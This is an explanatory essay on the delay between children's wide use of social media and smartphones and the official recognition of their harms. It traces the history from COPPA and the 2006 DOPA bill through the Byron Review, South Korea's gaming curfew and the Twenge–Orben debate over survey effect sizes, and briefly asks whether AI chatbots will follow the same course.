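# How long societies took to recognise the harms of social media and smartphones to children, and whether AI will follow the same course

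## What counts as recognising a harm, and how the delay is measured

Social platforms are services such as Instagram and TikTok, where users hold accounts, post, and see a feed that software selects for them. These platforms and smartphones reached most teenagers in rich countries between about 2004 and 2015. Most of the binding rules meant to protect children from these products date from after 2018, and the largest court judgments against the companies came only in 2026.

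Rules on social media and smartphones came long after the products, and the reasons for that delay matter in practice now that children use AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer in conversation using a language model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Three years later, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten use one every day. Finding out whether the earlier delay is happening again requires measuring it first, and people can disagree about when it started and ended.

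### When children began to use the products

Facebook started in early 2004 as a site for Harvard students and spread from college to college (boyd and Ellison, 2008, *Social Network Sites*). It let in high school students from September 2005. On 26 September 2006 it announced that anyone aged 13 or over with a valid email address could join (Facebook, 2006). The age limit came from the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which bars websites from collecting information on children under 13 without a parent's permission. Many popular sites copied the limit into their terms of service (O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson, 2011, *The Impact of Social Media on Children, Adolescents, and Families*). Apple's first iPhone followed in 2007 and Instagram in 2010.

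MySpace reached teenagers before Facebook did. They had been joining it in large numbers since 2004, and it changed its rules to admit minors. By the time boyd and Ellison were writing, 55% of American teenagers who went online had a profile on some platform. Britain was a little behind. Ofcom's *Children and parents* (2015), an annual survey by the UK communications regulator, found that 40% of all 12-to-15-year-olds had a social media profile in 2007, most of them on Bebo. By 2015 the figure was 74%, and Facebook and Instagram had replaced Bebo. So 2006 is a fair starting year for social platforms, though perhaps slightly early for Britain.

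Smartphones came later and faster.

| Year | UK, ages 12–15 | US teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35% own one | no figure |
| 2011 | 41% own one | 23% own one (ages 12–17) |
| 2012 | 62% own one | 37% own one (ages 12–17) |
| 2014 | 65% own one | 73% own one or have access to one (ages 13–17, September 2014 to March 2015) |
| 2015 | 69% own one | no figure |

Britain passed the halfway mark between Ofcom's 2011 and 2012 surveys. The 2011 figure comes from MediaLaws' *OFCOM*, which carries the text of the regulator's 2012 announcement. The American date is harder to establish because the survey method changed. Pew Research Center's *Teens and Technology 2013* (2013) used telephone interviews and counted ownership, while Pew Research Center (2015) used an online questionnaire, dropped the 12-year-olds and counted access as well. Pew declined to compare percentages across the change. Most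 American teenagers did not own a smartphone in the autumn of 2012, and most had access to one by early 2015, but any more exact date would be a guess.

Mobile phones were not new to these children. Ofcom found that 82% of British 12-to-15-year-olds already owned one in 2005, a higher share than ten years later. But phones had come to do more. Internet use in that age group rose from 8 hours a week in 2005 to 18.9 in 2015, and by then 24% of American teenagers told Pew they were online "almost constantly".

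### Five milestones and a range of delays

The recognition lag is the time from when children begin to use a technology widely to a chosen milestone in the response to its harms. Useful milestones are the first expert warning, the first large study, an official health advisory, the first binding rule, and the first court judgment against a company.

If the delay is measured from 2006, the first of these warnings took about 5 years. It came in March 2011, when the American Academy of Pediatrics published O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson's report warning doctors and parents about the risks of social media. The U.S. Surgeon General's health advisory, *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023), came after about 17 years. Australia's minimum-age law, which bars platforms from giving accounts to people under 16, took effect in December 2025, after about 19 years. Measuring instead from 2012, the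 first year most British 12- to 15-year-olds had a smartphone, shortens the last two delays by six years and means the paediatricians' warning came before the start of the period.

| Event | Year | Years after 2006 | Years after 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatricians' warning (US) | 2011 | 5 | one year before |
| Phone restrictions in schools begin to spread | 2018 | 12 | 6 |
| Surgeon General's advisory (US) | 2023 | 17 | 11 |
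| Age limit takes effect (Australia) | 2025 | 19 | 13 |
| Largest court judgments against platform companies | 2026 | 20 | 14 |

Depending on the milestone used, one can correctly say that doctors spoke up within five years or that recognition took two decades. What each milestone obliges anyone to do seems a better guide than its date. The 2011 report was guidance for clinicians, and the Academy's clinical reports expire after five years unless it reaffirms them. An advisory from the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public voice on health, is a public statement with recommendations. Only a rule or a judgment forces a company to change something, so the longer figures matter most to a child with an account.

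A binding rule should count as the first only if it addresses the harm in question. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is older than Facebook, so counting it would make the delay negative. But it deals with data collection, and a site that keeps out under-13s has no further duty under it to protect the 14-year-olds it lets in. The delay also differs by country, since it ended in Australia in 2025 but continues in countries without such a law.

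The first large study is even harder to date, because the date depends on what kind of study counts. Boyd and Ellison noted that a lack of experiments, and of studies following the same people over time, limited what researchers could say about causes. Seventeen years after the starting date, the U.S. Surgeon General still described most of the research as correlational and focused mainly on adults and young adults.

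### Different harms came to notice at different times

The phrase "the harms of social media" covers at least six complaints, each with its own history: contact with predators, bullying, depression and anxiety, loss of sleep, harmful content, and distraction in class.

Fear of sexual predators came first, taking hold in the United States after News Corporation bought MySpace in July 2005. Within about a year, members of Congress had proposed keeping young people off such sites in schools and libraries. Boyd and Ellison called the episode a moral panic and judged from the research that people had exaggerated the danger. Researchers turned to bullying at about the same time, and by 2011 the paediatricians ranked it as the most common online risk for teenagers.

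Depression entered the official literature in that same 2011 report, under the name "Facebook depression", and drew immediate objections. Tanner (2011), in *Docs warn about Facebook use and teen depression*, reported that researchers disagreed over whether it was a distinct condition. Two days later Collier (2011), a writer on children's internet safety, argued in *'Facebook depression' claim is research-challenged* that the studies the paediatricians cited did not support the claim.

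The paediatricians mentioned sleep only in passing in 2011. By 2023 the Surgeon General could cite a review of 42 studies that consistently linked heavy use with poor or short sleep. The meaning of "harmful content" changed from "inappropriate" material that a child might stumble on to footage of self-harm that a platform's own software might recommend. The paediatricians did not list distraction in class as a risk, and they counted class blogs and online homework groups among the benefits. Governments took up distraction in earnest from 2018, when they began to restrict phones in schools.

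The 2011 list consists mostly of harms caused by people, including bullies, strangers, advertisers, and teenagers who post too much about themselves. The 2023 advisory adds features of the product, such as push notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll. Harms that come from design therefore took longer to recognise than the 2011 date suggests.

### What studies can show

A government or court recognises a harm when it acts on it, whether or not studies have shown the harm. The predator scare led to bills in Congress despite thin evidence. In principle, authorities could also take years to act on solid findings. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what each type of study can establish.

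A correlational study measures whether two things occur together. In one that the Surgeon General cites, covering 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, those who used social media more also slept worse, felt worse about their bodies and had more symptoms of depression. The link was stronger for girls. This doesn't show that social media caused these problems, because unhappy teenagers may spend longer online, or trouble at home may cause both. Following the same people over time helps show which came first. A study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 did this and allowed for their earlier mental health. It found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health outcomes. Trouble at home could still explain some of that increase.

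A natural experiment uses an accident of history, such as a staggered launch, in place of random assignment. Facebook reached some American colleges earlier than others, so economists could compare students who had it with students who did not yet have it. Across 359,827 survey observations, its arrival was associated with a 9% rise in depression over the baseline and a 12% rise in anxiety. The causal inference holds if the order in which colleges got Facebook was unrelated to how their students' mental health was already changing. The data also cover college students using Facebook as it was in the mid-2000s, so the findings may not apply to a 13-year-old on TikTok.

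A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, which spreads other influences, such as trouble at home, evenly between the groups, so that later differences can be attributed to the condition. In a small trial with college students, limiting social media to 30 minutes a day for three weeks led to significant improvements in depression. In another trial, adults who deactivated a platform for four weeks improved in well-being by about 25–40% as much as people do with psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. But participants know which group they are in and may report what they think the researchers expect. The trials also last weeks, while children use the platforms for years. And a student who quits alone still has friends who make plans on the platform, so the results may be a poor guide to what would happen if a whole school or country stopped together.

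Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers compare results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores in a group are. Suppose teenagers average 10 points on a depression questionnaire and about two-thirds of them score between 5 and 15. The SD is then 5 points, and something that raises the average by 1 point has an effect of 0.2 SD. That would move a teenager from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Researchers conventionally call an effect of this size small.

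Much of the disagreement is about small effects, because the same number can look trivial or serious. Suppose 10% of teenagers score above the cut-off for likely depression, scores follow a bell curve, and the whole curve shifts upward by only 0.1 SD. Hardly anyone would notice the change in a single child, but the share above the cut-off would rise to nearly 12%. In a country of 4 million teenagers, that is about 75,000 more above the cut-off. An average can also hide a large effect on a few children when the rest are unaffected.

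### Why "lag" is itself a contested word

Measuring a delay in recognising harm assumes that there was harm to recognise, and researchers disagree about how much there was. The Surgeon General's advisory found "ample indicators" of a profound risk but concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether social media is safe enough for children. By contrast, *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), a peer-reviewed article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, blames weak research for a "misunderstanding of social media harms" and asks scientists to correct the same faults before they study children and AI.

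Better studies could narrow the part of this dispute that is about effect sizes, but the rest is about the burden of proof. The Surgeon General argued that children cannot wait years for the full answer, so doubt about safety is reason enough to act. The opposing view is that a government that acts on doubtful evidence risks repeating 2006, when the fastest official reaction in this history was to a danger that researchers thought overblown. The measured delay is 17 or 19 years whether the average harm turns out to be small or large. If the harm is small, some of that time was simply needed to find out, but if it is large, the delay covered the entire adolescence of two successive groups of teenagers.

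## 1998 to 2011: early warnings about predators, bullying and time online

The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, before any of the platforms that teenagers later joined in large numbers existed. Facebook's minimum age of 13 comes from this law. Over the next 13 years, American and British officials worried mainly about strangers and unsuitable material, doctors also worried about bullying and depression, and South Korea passed a law about time spent gaming.

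### Why 13, and why nobody checked

COPPA, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, sets different requirements for different types of site, according to the Mercatus Center's *Protecting Children Online*. A site directed at children must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from any user. A site for a general audience has that duty only when it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Whether a site is directed at children depends on its images, language and overall presentation rather than its owner's intentions, according to *Moving the United States into the 21st Century*, a law journal article.

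Social platforms depend on names, photographs and lists of friends, so admitting ten-year-olds would have meant finding and verifying a parent for each of them. It was much cheaper to ban under-13s in the terms of service. The law allowed companies to check ages, but its "actual knowledge" test made it safer not to check closely. A company that checked properly would discover children it then had to remove or get parental consent for, and it could usually avoid this by accepting whatever birth date a child typed in.

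In 2011 O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson wrote that lying about their age had become common among preteens, and that some parents did it too. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that year that he wanted under-13s on the site and that COPPA stood in the way. "That will be a fight we take on at some point," he said, as Watters (2011) reported in *Rethinking COPPA in the Age of Social Media*.

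The age limit of 13 also misled parents. Jargon (2022) pointed out in *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* that it looks like a film rating, as if someone had judged the content suitable for a 13-year-old, though nobody had. Congress has since debated a broader test than actual knowledge. The Reason Foundation objected in *Congress doesn't need to abandon the "actual knowledge" standard* that companies would protect themselves by collecting more data about users of every age, which is a real problem for a law whose purpose is privacy.

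### The 2006 bill against predators

The predator scare that followed News Corporation's purchase of MySpace led to the Deleting Online Predators Act, or DOPA. The Congressional Record's *Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006) contains the bill's text and the floor debate. The bill would have required schools and libraries that received federal discounts on internet service to block minors' access to commercial social networking sites and chat rooms. Schools could have made exceptions for educational use under adult supervision, and libraries could have made them with a parent's permission. The bill would also have required the Federal Trade Commission to issue a public alert about online predators.

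The House of Representatives passed DOPA on 26 July 2006 by 410 votes to 15. The bill had gone straight to the floor, bypassing the committee responsible for it. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Approves Online Predators Bill* (2006) quotes Judy Biggert, an Illinois Republican, calling MySpace and similar sites "new hunting grounds for child predators". The bill never became law, and ProPublica's legislative tracker, *H.R.5319*, lists its last major action as 27 July.

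Some who voted for the bill didn't think it would work. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported it to "move the process forward" but complained that it did nothing about children online at home. Bart Stupak of Michigan said that in six oversight hearings with 38 witnesses, nobody had mentioned exploitation in schools or libraries. The American Library Association objected that the blocks would most affect children with no internet connection at home.

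The main statistic was weaker than it sounded. In a sentence about predators, the bill's findings cited the Attorney General for the claim that one in five children "has been approached sexually on the Internet". Fred Upton, who managed the bill on the floor, described the same fifth as having received "unwanted sexual solicitations", which could come from classmates as well as adult strangers.

### Two official reviews in 2008

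In January 2008 the attorneys general of the American states announced safety principles for social networking after an agreement with MySpace. A task force followed in February to find out how far technology could protect minors. It had 29 members from companies, non-profit organisations and universities, according to the Berkman Center's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report*. The group commissioned a literature review, assessed 40 products, including age verification and filtering tools, and asked eight leading social networks what they were already doing to protect minors.

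The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008) contradicted much of the 2006 debate. Bullying and harassment, mostly by peers, were the most frequent threats. Young people reported sexual solicitation by other minors more often than by adults. In the criminal cases researchers had studied, victims were typically teenagers past puberty who knew they were meeting an adult man for sex. A child's psychological state and family life predicted risk better than which sites the child used. The task force advised the attorneys general not to endorse any single technology, and noted that almost all the products raised privacy or security problems.

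There are two reasons to be cautious about the task force's findings. First, Facebook, MySpace and Google were members, and they would have had to build any checks it recommended. Second, much of the research on predators predated social networks, so the reassuring findings described an older internet. The task force acknowledged this gap and asked companies to give researchers anonymised data, but it could not compel them to, and its report changed no law.

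Britain's Prime Minister commissioned a broader review, asking Tanya Byron, a clinical psychologist, to examine the risks to children from the internet and video games. Byron (2008), in *Safer Children in a Digital World*, sorted online risks into content (what a child sees), contact (who approaches the child) and conduct (what the child does), a scheme she took from the EU Kids Online research project. She thought looking for direct cause and effect was often too simplistic, partly because the necessary experiments would be unethical. But she didn't treat mixed evidence as proof of safety, and proposed managing the probability of harm instead, much as parents teach a child to cross the road in stages.

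Her proposals aimed to reduce harmful material on popular sites, tighten limits on children's access to it, and build the resilience of children who met it anyway. She asked for a national council reporting to the Prime Minister, parental-control software on home computers, and a code of practice on how quickly sites should take material down. She wanted such codes to be voluntary wherever possible. She warned against treating age verification as a "silver bullet".

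The government accepted every recommendation, according to the UK Government's *The Byron Review Action Plan*, and launched the council in September 2008. *10 years since the Byron Review* (2018), by the children's charity NSPCC, found that only 13 of the 38 recommendations had been fully implemented. The British delay therefore came despite an official warning in 2008. The government agreed with all of it but relied largely on companies to act voluntarily.

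### "Facebook depression"

In a clinical report published by the American Academy of Pediatrics in March 2011, O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson wrote that researchers had proposed a phenomenon called "Facebook depression", in which young people spend a great deal of time on social media and then begin to show classic symptoms of depression. They suggested that the intensity of the online world might trigger it in some young people.

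They gave six references for this. Four were news or web items from a science news site, a trend-spotting site, the *Daily Telegraph* and a student newspaper. Larry Magid, who went through the references for his site, Larry's World, found that a first-year linguistics student had written the student newspaper article. She reported that 18.2% of students at her college were depressed and concluded that about 18 of every 100 Facebook friends probably were too.

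The other two were journal studies. The psychologist Joanne Davila of Stony Brook University, who led one of them, objected publicly that it contained no data on Facebook and depression (Davila, 2011). By her account, the idea came from a newspaper interview about another subject. She and a colleague, Lisa Starr, had interviewed 83 girls at about age 13 and again a year later, and found that girls who talked more with friends about their problems had more symptoms of depression. When a reporter asked how this might apply to social networking, they speculated. The *Telegraph* presented the speculation as a finding, under a headline about excessive chatting on Facebook, and other outlets repeated it. Davila and Starr tried to get corrections and failed. Two years later the paediatricians cited both the newspaper story and Davila's paper, which was about teenage romance.

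Magid called the condition made-up and the academic references irrelevant. The second charge goes slightly too far, since the remaining study did deal with types of internet use, depression and social anxiety, but a study of general internet use can't establish a new illness caused by Facebook. O'Keeffe told Magid that she had also relied on clinical observations, which the report did not document, and that the condition "affects a small group of kids". She said Facebook magnified feelings that a child already had, which is a more modest and plausible claim than the one that reached parents.

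Social media could still affect depression, and Davila had a manuscript under review on whether the amount and quality of social networking were associated with depressive symptoms. But the warning, though authoritative, had gone further than its evidence, which gave critics a good reason to distrust the next one. Collier, who attacked the depression passage, thought much of the other advice was good. It told doctors to encourage families to make a plan for online use, talk regularly, and supervise children by taking part instead of using monitoring software.

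### South Korea's midnight ban

While American doctors were writing guidance, South Korea passed a law with criminal penalties to restrict online gaming, which many Koreans had come to see as an addiction problem among the young. Earlier bills had failed in 2005, twice in 2008 and again in 2009, according to Mielewczyk (2022), in *Korean Regulation of the Shutdown Law*. The law took effect on 20 November 2011 and barred companies from providing online games to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Violators faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won (under US$10,000). From January 2012 a separate law also required game operators to verify players' names and ages, obtain a parent's consent for minors, and limit playing time if the parent or child asked. These rules were far stricter than anything COPPA required of Facebook.

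Researchers could test the ban's effects because it applied only to teenagers below a certain age. Park and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, used a national survey of teenagers from 2011 to 2015, with about 142,000 respondents young enough for the ban to cover and about 102,000 who were too old. They compared how the two groups changed over time, so that any trend common to all teenagers would cancel out. In 2012 the younger group's internet use fell by 3.6 minutes a day relative to the older group's. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013, and by 2014 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Internet addiction and hours of sleep did not change.

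Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, found slightly larger effects in the 2011 and 2012 surveys. Sleep increased by 1.5 minutes and the probability of internet addiction fell by 0.7 percentage points, but the probability of being a heavy internet user rose by 1.6 points.

An average loss of 3.6 minutes could also mean that one child in 20 lost 73 minutes of late-night play and the rest lost nothing, and those few might be the children the law was meant to protect. But *Protecting Consumers from Themselves*, a *Marketing Science* study of individual play and spending records, found that the ban reduced play among average gamers, reduced it less among heavy gamers, and was associated with more play among the heaviest.

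About a month after the curfew began, TechSpot reported that young players were finding ways around it. The larger problem was that the law did not keep up with children's habits. When ministries announced the repeal in 2021, they said that many children now played mobile games, which the curfew did not cover, and that children mainly went online to watch videos or use social media. They also argued that the state had infringed on children's right to decide for themselves, as Bahk (2021) reported in *Korea to lift game curfew for children*.

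Minecraft, a building game popular with children, became adults-only in South Korea after Microsoft moved it to an account system that Koreans had to be 19 to join, and more than 100,000 people signed a petition against the curfew law, according to PC Gamer's *South Korea is getting rid of its controversial gaming curfew law*. The curfew ended on 1 January 2022, but families could still request limits. China tightened its limits in 2021, allowing minors three hours of online gaming a week.

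The Korean evidence covers only one kind of product at one time of night, so it can't show whether the minimum-age laws of the 2020s will work. But it suggests that a rule written for a single product can become obsolete within ten years even when companies obey it.

### Strangers and content, but rarely the product

The 2008 reviewers were right that other children were a more common threat than predators, and that the children most at risk online were often those already in difficulty. But they and their contemporaries mostly overlooked the design of the sites themselves. DOPA listed five features for regulators to consider in defining a social networking site, including profiles, journals and communication between users, but not how the site decided what to show a child. Byron's categories of content, contact and conduct have no obvious place for it either. O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson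 came closest when they warned about advertisements that track a user's browsing.

Worries about compulsive use centred on video games. Byron dealt with excessive use in her chapter on games, and South Korea legislated on excessive gaming. O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson wrote only one sentence about internet addiction, although they reported a poll in which 22% of teenagers logged on to their favourite social site more than ten times a day. They asked nothing of the companies. American juries did not hear claims that platforms were addictive by design until the 2020s.

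The effects of near-universal use were even harder to see. The task force's research compared children with one another. This is a sensible way to find out who is most at risk, but it cannot detect a change that affects every child, including a pupil without an account whose classmates have all moved their social lives onto a platform.

Some of this is clear only in hindsight. O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson used figures showing that only 25% of teenagers used a mobile phone for social media, so nobody could yet have studied what happened when nearly all of them did. In March 2008, however, Byron had listed the changing risks of mobile internet access among the matters that the new council should keep under review. Four years later, most British 12-to-15-year-olds owned a smartphone.

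## 2012 to 2019: rising teenage distress and the argument over smartphones

Between 2010 and 2015, as smartphones became ordinary among teenagers, the share of American girls who reported many symptoms of depression rose by more than half. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, blamed phones for much of this rise in her 2017 *Atlantic* article, *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* In January 2019 two Oxford researchers published a reanalysis of the same American surveys, together with a British one, and found a link between technology and well-being so weak that they saw no case for changing policy. Both sides used public data, but they disagreed about which teenagers, screens and statistics to look at.

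### What the American surveys recorded

Monitoring the Future has surveyed American pupils in three school years, aged roughly 13 to 18, every year since 1991. In *Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates Among U.S. Adolescents*, Twenge, Joiner and colleagues (2018) used six statements from the survey, such as "Life often seems meaningless", which pupils rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). They classed pupils who averaged 3 or more as high in depressive symptoms, which is not a diagnosis. They also used a survey that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs in high schools every other year, and the CDC's suicide records. The two surveys together covered 506,820 teenagers.

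| US teenagers | Late 1990s | 2010 or 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls high in depressive symptoms | 18% | 17% | 26% |
| Boys high in depressive symptoms | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| Girls with a suicide-related answer | 45% | 41% | 45% |
| Boys with a suicide-related answer | 28% | 28% | 26% |
| Suicides per 100,000 girls aged 13–18 | 1.99 | 2.55 | 4.21 |
| Suicides per 100,000 boys aged 13–18 | 9.08 | 8.07 | 9.76 |

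A suicide-related answer means that in the past year the pupil had felt sad or hopeless for at least two weeks, or had considered, planned or attempted suicide. The middle figures are from 2011 for those rows and from 2010 for the other rows.

Girls account for nearly all of the rise in depressive symptoms. The share of girls with high symptoms had barely changed in two decades before it rose from 18% in 2012 to 22% in 2013 and 25% in 2014. The other measures look less dramatic when compared with the late 1990s. Girls gave suicide-related answers about as often in 2015 as they had then, and boys gave them slightly less often. The starting year also matters. Twenge wrote in *The Atlantic* that boys' depressive symptoms had risen by 21%, measuring from 2012, which was their lowest year. Measured from 2010, the share of boys with high symptoms rose by 9%. She acknowledged that the teenage suicide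 rate had been even higher in the 1990s, and added that about four times as many Americans now took antidepressants.

Girls' depression kept rising after 2015. Twenge (2020), in *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, reported that 13.1% of girls aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2005 and 19.9% did in 2017. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, of New York University, gave later CDC figures in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023), published in his newsletter, After Babel. The share of high school girls who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in the results that the CDC released in early 2023.

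### More illness or better counting?

Clinics were also seeing more young people. Caseloads at 93 American university counselling centres rose by 30% between 2009–10 and 2014–15. Twenge and colleagues pointed out that better outreach or a greater willingness to ask for help could also explain the increase, so they used surveys that question a cross-section of pupils, whether or not they have sought help.

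Hospital records raise a similar problem. Twenge noted that hospital admissions for self-harm had tripled among girls aged 10 to 14, and argued that greater awareness or openness could not explain such behaviour. I think that is only partly right. Hospital records include a case only if someone brings the child in and the staff recognise the injury as deliberate and record it that way. Doctors who screen more teenagers for depression will find more of it. American hospitals also switched to new diagnostic codes in October 2015. None of this explains why girls' survey answers worsened in 2013 and 2014, but it makes the size of the hospital increase uncertain.

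Suicide figures depend much less on who seeks help, so they are the hardest to explain away. But they fit the smartphone explanation imperfectly. Between 2010 and 2012, when most American teenagers still had no smartphone, the rate among girls rose from 2.55 to 3.19 per 100,000, almost two-fifths of the whole increase from 2010 to 2015. Either phones did severe harm to a minority who got them early, or something else was also pushing the rate up.

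Comparisons between countries could help to settle this, since smartphones spread through most rich countries at about the same time. The evidence for Britain was thinner than for the United States. Twenge wrote that mental health problems had risen similarly among teenagers in the United Kingdom and Canada, but she gave no figures and cited an unpublished review that she and Haidt had compiled. Haidt's *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* added Australia and New Zealand, and dated the start of the rise in all five countries to around 2012.

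All five countries are mainly English-speaking. Their teenagers share much of the same online culture, and their doctors and schools share many ideas about mental illness. Sceptics point to countries where teenagers took up phones just as quickly but the trend is weak or absent. If they are right, phones can't be enough on their own to cause the trend, though they might still do harm in combination with something the five countries have in common.

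### Twenge's case against phones

Twenge had studied differences between generations for 25 years when, by her account, the trends in her data changed abruptly around 2012. She adapted an article from her forthcoming book for the September 2017 issue of *The Atlantic*. The journal *Clinical Psychological Science* had accepted the study behind it in July but did not publish it until November. Parents could therefore read the claim about three months before most researchers could examine the analysis.

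She claimed that "much of this deterioration can be traced to their phones." Her first argument was timing, because smartphone ownership among Americans passed 50% in 2012. That figure covers the whole population, and teenagers reached 50% later, so the match is looser than it looked. Even so, a rise in depression from 2013 onwards still fits the years when teenagers were getting smartphones.

Twenge also compared teenagers with one another. In Monitoring the Future, 13- and 14-year-olds who spent ten or more hours a week on social media were 56% more likely to say they were unhappy than those who spent less. Those who saw friends in person more than average were 20% less likely to be unhappy. She proposed that phones crowd out time with friends, make it painfully clear who has been left out of a gathering, and cut into sleep. The number of teenagers who met friends almost daily fell by more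 than 40% between 2000 and 2015, though part of that decline must predate the smartphone.

She told readers that these comparisons could not prove causation. As evidence that unhappiness was not simply driving teenagers online, she cited a study in which researchers texted college students five times a day for two weeks. The more the students had used Facebook, the worse they felt afterwards, but feeling bad did not lead them to use it more.

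In the journal study, Twenge and colleagues made the reasoning more formal by setting two tests for any possible cause, since nobody can randomly assign teenagers to grow up in 1995 or 2015. The cause had to be associated with poor mental health among individuals, and it had to rise or fall over the years in step with the trend in mental health. Unemployment and the stock market failed the second test. So did television, because teenagers' viewing was not rising. Homework failed the first, since pupils who did more of it had slightly fewer symptoms. The three activities that passed both tests were using electronic devices, using social media, and reading news on the internet.

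A very small correlation was enough to pass the first test. Across the whole sample, the correlation between reading internet news and depressive symptoms was 0.00, where 1 is a perfect match, and it reached 0.01 only after the researchers adjusted for other factors. For social media the correlation was 0.05, or 0.03 after adjusting for sex, race, family background and region. It was 0.06 among girls and 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, among boys.

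The CDC survey's question about electronic devices produced the more striking results. Among teenagers who used them for five or more hours on a school day, 48% gave a suicide-related answer, against 29% of those who used them for one hour. But the question covered games consoles and computers as well as phones, and the CDC changed its examples over the years, adding smartphones only in 2013. Some of the apparent rise in device use may come from the new wording.

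A rough calculation shows that these correlations can't easily explain the national trend. Girls' average depression score rose by 0.27 SD between 2010 and 2015. If a girl whose social media use is 1 SD higher scores 0.06 SD higher on depression, and if social media causes all of that difference, then average use would have to rise by 4.5 SD to produce the trend. Average use on a five-point scale could not rise that much in five years. Unless the survey measured social media use very badly, either something else caused the trend or social media does harm in a way that comparisons between individual teenagers can't detect.

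Objections came quickly. Guernsey (2017) reported in *Slate* in August that the psychologist Sarah Rose Cavanagh had already called the evidence "cherry-picked". *New-Media Screen Time Is Not (Necessarily) Linked to Depression*, a later commentary in the same journal as the study, raised seven concerns about the study's methods and argued that its near-zero correlations contradicted its title and conclusions.

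### Sixty thousand versions of one analysis

Amy Orben, then a doctoral student at Oxford, had criticised Twenge's paper in a blog post when it came out. She was concerned that such surveys could be analysed in so many ways. Monitoring the Future contains 13 usable questions on mood and self-esteem, and published studies had combined them in many ways. Someone who tries several combinations and reports one can find almost any result without intending to mislead. In samples of this size, even a tiny correlation passes the usual test of statistical significance.

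In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, Orben describes the remedy that she and her supervisor Andrew Przybylski used, called specification curve analysis. The researcher lists every defensible choice at each step, runs the analysis for each combination, and reports the whole range of results with the median. Their three main choices were which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and whether to adjust for factors such as family circumstances. They applied the method to both of Twenge's American surveys and to the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around the end of 2000. The three surveys included 355,358 teenagers between 2007 and 2016.

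"The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use" (2019) identified 372 defensible ways to analyse the CDC survey, 40,966 for Monitoring the Future and 603,979,752 for the British data. There were too many British analyses to run, so the paper used a selection of 20,004, for a total of just over 61,000 across the three datasets. It also tested 500 artificial versions of each dataset in which technology and well-being had no connection. None produced a median link as large as the real one, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

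The link between technology use and well-being was negative and very small. It was largest in the British data, where technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06. If teenagers were split into a heavier-using half and a lighter-using half, a correlation of that size would put about 52% of the heavier users in the less happy half of all teenagers, compared with about 48% of the lighter users. A parent could therefore infer almost nothing about how a child feels from how much the child uses screens.

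Even this modest result depended on the analyst's choices. More than a third of the British versions showed no negative link. When teenagers rated their own well-being, the median coefficient was −0.046, but when their parents rated it, the coefficient was roughly zero. Gloomy teenagers may report both more screen time and lower well-being, which would create a link between the two answers. For social media, the measures Twenge chose in Monitoring the Future gave a result at the 12th percentile of the range, near its negative end.

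To show how small the link was, Orben compared it with others in the same surveys. In the CDC survey, the link between being bullied and low well-being was more than four times as strong as the link for technology use. Eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link as technology use, and in the British data wearing glasses had a stronger one. The potato comparison was popular with newspapers. The journal article concluded that the effects were "too small to warrant policy change", while in the thesis Orben wrote "probably too small".

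### Girls, heavy users and social media alone

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in April 2020 with *Underestimating digital media harm*, a letter to the journal that had published the reanalysis. They argued that Orben and Przybylski had made six analytical decisions that lowered the correlation. Haidt has since called each decision defensible on its own, but his side objected to their combined effect.

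One decision was to average all kinds of technology. The main result covered television, games, the internet and even owning a computer. Orben's own figures for social media alone were larger:

| Survey | All technology, median coefficient | Social media only |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the Future (US) | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | −0.032 | −0.056 |

The Oxford analysis also combined boys and girls, although the rise in depression was mostly among girls. After Babel reports that Haidt, Twenge and two other researchers reran it with Orben and Przybylski's assumptions and reproduced the original results exactly. When they included only girls and only social media, the correlation rose to about 0.20. In the split-half example, about 56% of the heavier users and 44% of the lighter users would then be in the less happy half.

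Heavy use may matter more than average use. In many datasets the teenagers with the highest well-being use screens a little, and those who never use them do slightly worse. A straight line fitted to such a curve will look almost flat. Haidt and Twenge graphed data from another study of the same British cohort. Clinically relevant depressive symptoms were about three times as common among girls who used social media for five hours a day as among girls who didn't use it, and about twice as common among boys who used it that much as among boys who didn't use it. The correlation across all the children can still be tiny, because relatively few of them use social media that heavily and most heavy users are not depressed.

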